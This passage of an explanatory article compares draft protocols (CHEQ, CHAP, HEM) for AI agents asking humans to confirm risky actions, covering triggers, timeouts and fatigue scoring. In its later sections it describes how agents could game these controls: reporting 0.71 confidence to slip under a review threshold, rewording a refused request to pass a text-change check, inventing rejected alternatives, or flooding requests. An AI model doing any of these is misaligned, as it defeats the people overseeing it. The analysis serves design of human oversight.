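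6. If the user accepts, the service signs the details and sends them back, and the airline makes the booking.

The language model doesn't write what the user sees in step 5, so it can't describe a business-class ticket as coach. Similarly, a database server could show the owner which database it is about to wipe and how many orders that database contains, even if the agent has misidentified it.

CHEQ can also keep private information away from the model. To transfer money, the agent calls a bank tool that takes no account number or amount, and the user types both into the bank's own page. The agent receives only confirmation that the transfer went through.

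Rosenberg and colleagues expect that some users will want one trusted confirmation service for many companies. Those users would see the same screen for every purchase, transfer and deletion, even if no standard specified how it should look. They would recognise it easily, but if they got used to clicking through it for purchases, they might do the same for deletions.

The CHEQ draft, by Rosenberg and colleagues, has no field for the agent's uncertainty, allows only two answers, accept and reject, and sets no deadline. It also leaves the details of the signatures undecided. The draft expired in April 2026 without a second version.

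Two other proposals address parts of the same problem. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) has the approver sign the exact action, a one-time number and a validity period, so that nobody can reuse the approval for a different action. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) would record people's part in tasks that existing protocols handle, but the draft is deliberately incomplete and defines no message format.

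### The Human Escalation Mechanism

The most detailed proposal is *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026). HEM places a controller between the agent and whatever it acts on. The controller is ordinary software that checks each action against written rules, and the agent can't switch it off. When one of ten triggers occurs, the controller contacts a person. The June version describes what happens to the agent's work for each trigger.

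| Trigger | What sets it off | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | A rule reserves the action for a person | Stops |
| 2. Agent's doubt | The agent declares that it needs human judgement | Stops |
| 3. Monitored limit | The system reaches a state or value named in advance | Stops or continues, depending on the setting |
| 4. Invalid mission | The wider job has failed, or somebody has suspended or abandoned it | Stops |
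| 5. Conflicting laws | No action satisfies every law that applies | Stops |
| 6. Absolute harm | The agent comes across evidence of an extreme harm, such as a risk of genocide | Stops for good |
| 7. Illegal activity | The agent comes across evidence of, for example, money laundering | Stops if the evidence is conclusive |
| 8. Budget too small | The job would cost more than the budget allows | Doesn't start |
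| 9. Budget running low | Spending reaches a warning level, normally 80% | Continues to the next planned stopping point |
| 10. Budget used up | Nothing is left | Stops immediately |

While a request that stops the work is pending, the controller rejects every change the agent tries to make, including those it would normally allow. The agent can still read data and plan. It can't see who is on the contact list, which makes it harder to direct a request to the most lenient person.

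The person can choose from six decisions:

- **Approve** the action.
- **Approve with constraints**, such as a time limit.
- **Redirect** the agent to a different action.
- **Terminate** the session, with a written reason.
- **Defer**, to get more time.
- **Approve with payment**, if the budget is the problem.

After an owner approves an action, the controller checks it against the written rules again and blocks it if they forbid it, so a tired owner can't authorise something the company has banned.

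The June version of the list doesn't include a plain "no", so an owner who wants the agent to leave the database alone has to suggest another action or end the session. Sato's September version adds "deny", but only for two kinds of request made before an action, and even this is marked in the text as awaiting confirmation.

### The draft's standing

HEM is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. No IETF group has adopted it. The label "Standards Track" on its first page refers to the status Sato intends for it.

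The June version was due to expire on 10 December 2026. Sato replaced it in September with the seventh revision, which expires on 5 March 2027.

The text is still rough. The introduction to the June version refers to five triggers and five decisions, but the body defines ten triggers, sometimes refers to an eleventh, and defines six decisions. The September version corrects the number of decisions in most places, but its instructions for submitting one still allow "one of the five types". According to its notes, an earlier revision left out the text of several sections, including the whole section on timeouts. The September version also shortens the trigger definitions while describing them as unmodified, and drops the rules on which decisions each trigger allows. A developer would need both versions to build the system, and two developers could easily build different systems.

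CHAP is further along in this respect. Shahid and colleagues have published two working implementations, in different programming languages, that pass the same tests. They still call CHAP a draft and are holding back its highest level of compliance until more tests are ready.

### A doubtful deletion from trigger to timeout

Suppose the website's owner uses HEM for the overnight repair. A rule marks any database wipe as irreversible and requiring confirmation. The agent is 80% sure that db-7 is the test copy, and the wipe must start by 2:50. The owner has listed a colleague as a second contact and allowed 15 minutes for each contact.

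The request would contain these details, among others:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Policy |
| Reason for the policy | Safety: nobody can undo a wipe |
| Agent's goal | Repair the website's database |
| Requested action | Wipe db-7 |
| Agent's confidence | 0.80 |
| Current state | db-7 intact, repair under way |
| Contacts | The owner, then the colleague |
| Time for each | 15 minutes |

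If both people are asleep, the night goes like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:20 | The agent tries to wipe db-7. The controller blocks it and notifies the owner. |
| 2:25 and 2:30 | The owner gets reminders. |
| 2:35 | The owner's time runs out. The controller has 30 seconds to notify the colleague. |
| 2:40 and 2:45 | The colleague gets reminders. |
| 2:50 | The colleague's time runs out. The controller suspends the job, with the database intact. |

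If the owner wakes at 3:10 and approves the wipe, the controller rejects the approval because the request is closed. That is the right result here, since a repair started at 3:10 might not finish before the website has to be back online.

The default settings can cut longer deadlines short. The controller sends a reminder after five minutes of silence, and may send no more than three. If the third goes unanswered, it must treat the owner's time as up, even if the deadline hasn't passed. If it sends the reminders five minutes apart, an owner who was promised an hour gets about 20 minutes at most.

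The request also hides the agent's doubt. In the June version, the controller goes through the triggers in order and stops at the first one that applies. It checks the policy trigger before the agent's doubt, so the owner would learn that wipes need approval but not that the agent had asked for help. The only sign of doubt is a confidence level of 0.80, with no explanation of whether this is the chance that db-7 is the test copy or the chance that the repair will work. The September version adds a declaration in which the agent describes a limitation in plain language. The agent could write "I have not compared the address with the live one" there, but the controller sends the declaration only if the agent reports low confidence or admits that the task is beyond it.

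HEM separates some reasons for asking, with different codes for the agent's doubt and the company's policy. It also requires each policy to be labelled with its reason, such as safety, legal or contractual. An owner could use these codes to tell whether the agent is unsure or lacks authorisation, provided the controller sent every code that applied.

### Triggers outside the agent

Nine of the ten triggers don't require the agent to report doubt. Sato argues that a model may be badly calibrated, in an unfamiliar situation, influenced by hostile instructions, or trained to hide its uncertainty. In any of these cases, it could report high confidence just when a person is needed. For triggers 6 to 10, the draft therefore forbids the controller from waiting for the agent to report doubt.

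Research on agents supports basing escalation rules on the action an agent is about to take. Models differ widely in how readily they ask for help, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their work is right. A rule that stops an agent every time before it wipes data works equally well however often the agent asks for help.

The controller also has to log every case where an outside trigger fired but the agent had expressed no doubt. If people often refuse actions the agent was confident about, its owner has evidence of overconfidence from their own work, which is more useful than a benchmark score. Only refused actions count against the agent, because it can be rightly confident about a wipe that a rule reserves for a person.

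Some of the outside triggers still depend on a model. A spending limit needs only a counter, but trigger 7 can't fire until an agent or another program recognises evidence of money laundering. The draft leaves the method to the developer. Such a trigger doesn't require the agent to signal uncertainty, though it can still fail if the agent misinterprets the evidence.

A rule can also miss an action that the agent causes indirectly. In the incident that Antipov described, the agent gave the live database's address to a tool that then reset the database. A controller that searched the agent's commands for the word "wipe" would have allowed this, because the agent never sent a command to wipe the database. CHEQ has an advantage here because the service about to act applies the rule, and a database server receives the deletion whichever tool sends it.

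In CHEQ, the airline's rules trigger the request for confirmation, although Sato describes it as the agent's choice. An agent can avoid the request only if the server misidentifies it as a person. That could happen when an agent works through the user's own browser, because the server identifies agents by signs such as their account or network address.

The agent's own doubts are still useful. No rule written in advance will cover an instruction that contradicts an earlier email, and the agent may be the only one that has read both. A sensible design would use outside triggers for known dangers and let the agent raise anything else.

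Agents also need a safe way to stop when a trigger fires, as in the vehicle rules. When the budget runs out, HEM requires the controller to halt the agent at once, even if it is one step short of a planned stopping point. If that happened halfway through rebuilding the database, the website would stay offline until somebody paid. The warning at 80% is meant to prevent this, but it only helps if the remaining 20% is enough to finish the rebuild or restore the backup. Before the work starts, the owner could set aside part of the budget for restoring the backup.

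### When a correct message still fails

A standard confidence field makes it easy to build rules on unreliable numbers. Shahid and colleagues give an example of how a company might use their field, in which a person fully reviews work with confidence below 0.70, spot-checks work from 0.70 to 0.85, and reviews little or nothing above that. They leave the actual policy to each company.

In coding tests by Kaddour's group, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 61% on average after finishing its work, and Gemini 3 Pro put its own at 77%. Valid messages with those scores would send Claude's work to a full review and Gemini's to a spot check, although Gemini succeeded less often.

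A pending request blocks changes, so a faulty or hostile agent could also freeze a job by asking again and again. Sato requires a limit on how often an agent can escalate because of its own doubts, but doesn't set the number or explain what should happen to a genuine doubt that arrives after the limit. For agents that depart from their declared plan, the September version allows five separate requests in ten minutes, then combines the rest into one review. Combining requests seems better than dropping them, and it would work for doubts too.

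HEM also tries to detect people who approve without reading. The controller calculates a "human readiness score" from 0 to 1, using five measures:

| Measure | Weight | Lowest score when |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | 0.25 | Decisions take less than 3 seconds |
| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | The last ten are identical |
| Written reasons | 0.20 | The person gives none where the draft recommends them |
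| Length of session | 0.20 | The session exceeds its maximum length |
| Signs of emotional strain | 0.15 | All three signs are present |

If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another sign of fatigue, such as three consecutive approvals that each took under ten seconds, the person can't approve anything for 30 minutes. In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the approver's average time per request drops from 45 seconds to under three.

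With the default weights, it is surprisingly easy to stay above the limit of 0.40. An owner who has just started work and approves ten requests in two seconds each would score zero for both speed and variety. The draft doesn't recommend a written reason for a simple approval, so the measure for written reasons presumably keeps its full score, as do the other two. The total is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55. If nothing else changed and the maximum session were eight hours, the owner could go on like this for six and a half hours before the score fell below the limit.

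Another rule requires the controller to raise an alert instead of enforcing the break if more than 40% of the requests behind the low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes. This is meant to stop an attacker from tiring someone out on purpose, but most of an owner's requests may come from a single busy agent, in which case the rule would treat ordinary fatigue as an attack. The draft also requires a second contact wherever it uses fatigue detection, which rules out anyone who runs a website alone.

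A forced break might still help in a large company, but nobody appears to have tested one. It also wouldn't address the cause, since the purchasing agent's unanswered requests would be waiting when the approver came back. In hospitals, removing alarms that nobody needed worked better.

HEM's rules for delivery are sounder. The controller can't treat a message as delivered until the channel confirms it, and if delivery fails, it moves to the next contact immediately. Confirmation shows that the message reached a phone, but not that anyone read it. In the June version, Sato acknowledges that a person who approves everything without real review does not provide effective oversight, and suggests monitoring the quality of written reasons. In the September version, Sato leaves the question to a later document. Shahid and colleagues list a person who approves without reading among the things CHAP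 can't defend against.

Training could also teach a model to satisfy the format without making it more careful. If an agent loses points for interrupting people, and the controller asks a person about anything below 0.70 confidence, the agent may learn to report 0.71. Its reports would still be in the correct format, but the number would no longer reflect how confident it is. No one seems to have tested this with agents yet, but it is the obvious result to expect when a model's score depends on a number it chooses.

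One of HEM's rules shows how easily this could happen. If the owner refuses to clarify a request, the agent may try the same action again only if it describes its goal in a "materially distinct" way. The controller can test this by checking whether at least 30% of the text has changed. An agent could pass by rewording the same request, and training that rewards finished tasks would favour agents that do this.

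Sato anticipates some of these problems. When an agent departs from its plan, it must list the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, and he warns that it could invent the list afterwards to look thorough. The controller can check that any earlier plans the agent lists exist, but not that the agent considered them. The draft also bans wording that pushes people toward a choice. "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but adding "unfortunately" is not. A program can remove the obvious cases by searching for such words, but a model could learn to persuade without them.

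### What Article 14 requires

Sato presents HEM as the technical specification for human oversight that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for. In his summary of the article, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, notice problems, and intervene or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and be free to disregard that output.

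These requirements concern what people can do. The article doesn't specify when an agent should ask for help, how it should express doubt or how long it should wait. Its most specific rule on approval applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

HEM could help a company meet some of these requirements, since it lets people stop an agent and records their decisions. But Sato matched the draft to the law himself, and parts of his mapping are wrong. His table puts automatic logging under Article 14, but the Act covers it in Article 12. He also cites a paragraph 14(3)(d) as requiring human review in certain fields, but the Act has no such paragraph. The draft includes a warning that it isn't legal advice and doesn't guarantee compliance.

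Article 14 covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date when the article would start to apply to most of these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that repairs a small shop's database wouldn't normally be high-risk.

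Standards bodies are also working on oversight, mostly at a more general level than a message format. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the Act. Internationally, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200 in 2024, a technical specification on keeping AI systems controllable that covers how control passes to and from a system. They have also been preparing guidance on human oversight. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee their systems. NIST began a separate initiative on standards for agents in early 2026. None of this work appears to set a confidence scale or a warning symbol that every agent must use.

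### Which layers the proposals fix

The table compares the protocols, the proposals and the law by layer.

| | Format | Meaning | Threshold | Appearance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | A message and a form | Accept, decline and cancel | Open | Open | No rule for the action if nobody answers |
| A2A | A task state and a message | "Input required", without a standard reason | Open | Open | Open |
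| CHEQ | The action, its details and the date | Accept and reject | Rules set by each service | Open | The action waits for acceptance |
| CHAP | Fields for confidence, risk, deadlines and reviews | Decisions defined, confidence not | Open | Open | A default answer for short questions |
| HEM | A detailed, signed request | Triggers and decisions defined, confidence not | Ten triggers, with many limits set locally | Order and wording of options only | Blocked changes, deadlines, further contacts and a final fallback |
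| Article 14 | Open | Open | Open | Open | People must be able to override and stop the system |

HEM comes closest to fixing meanings, because all its users must use the same names for triggers and decisions. It is less exact about degrees of certainty. Evidence of illegal activity can be "suspicious", "probable" or "evident". "Probable" means that several signs strongly point to a violation, but the draft gives no percentage. American intelligence analysts use "probable" for a chance of 55% to 80%, so a compliance officer who has worked with both scales could easily misjudge how strong the evidence is.

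No proposal specifies how a request must look. HEM limits each option's label to 80 characters and requires the options to be in random or alphabetical order. It lets each company choose how to deliver the request, and suggests phone notifications, email and messaging apps. Two products could follow the draft exactly even if one filled the owner's screen with a red warning and the other sent the same request as a text message that appeared among messages from friends.
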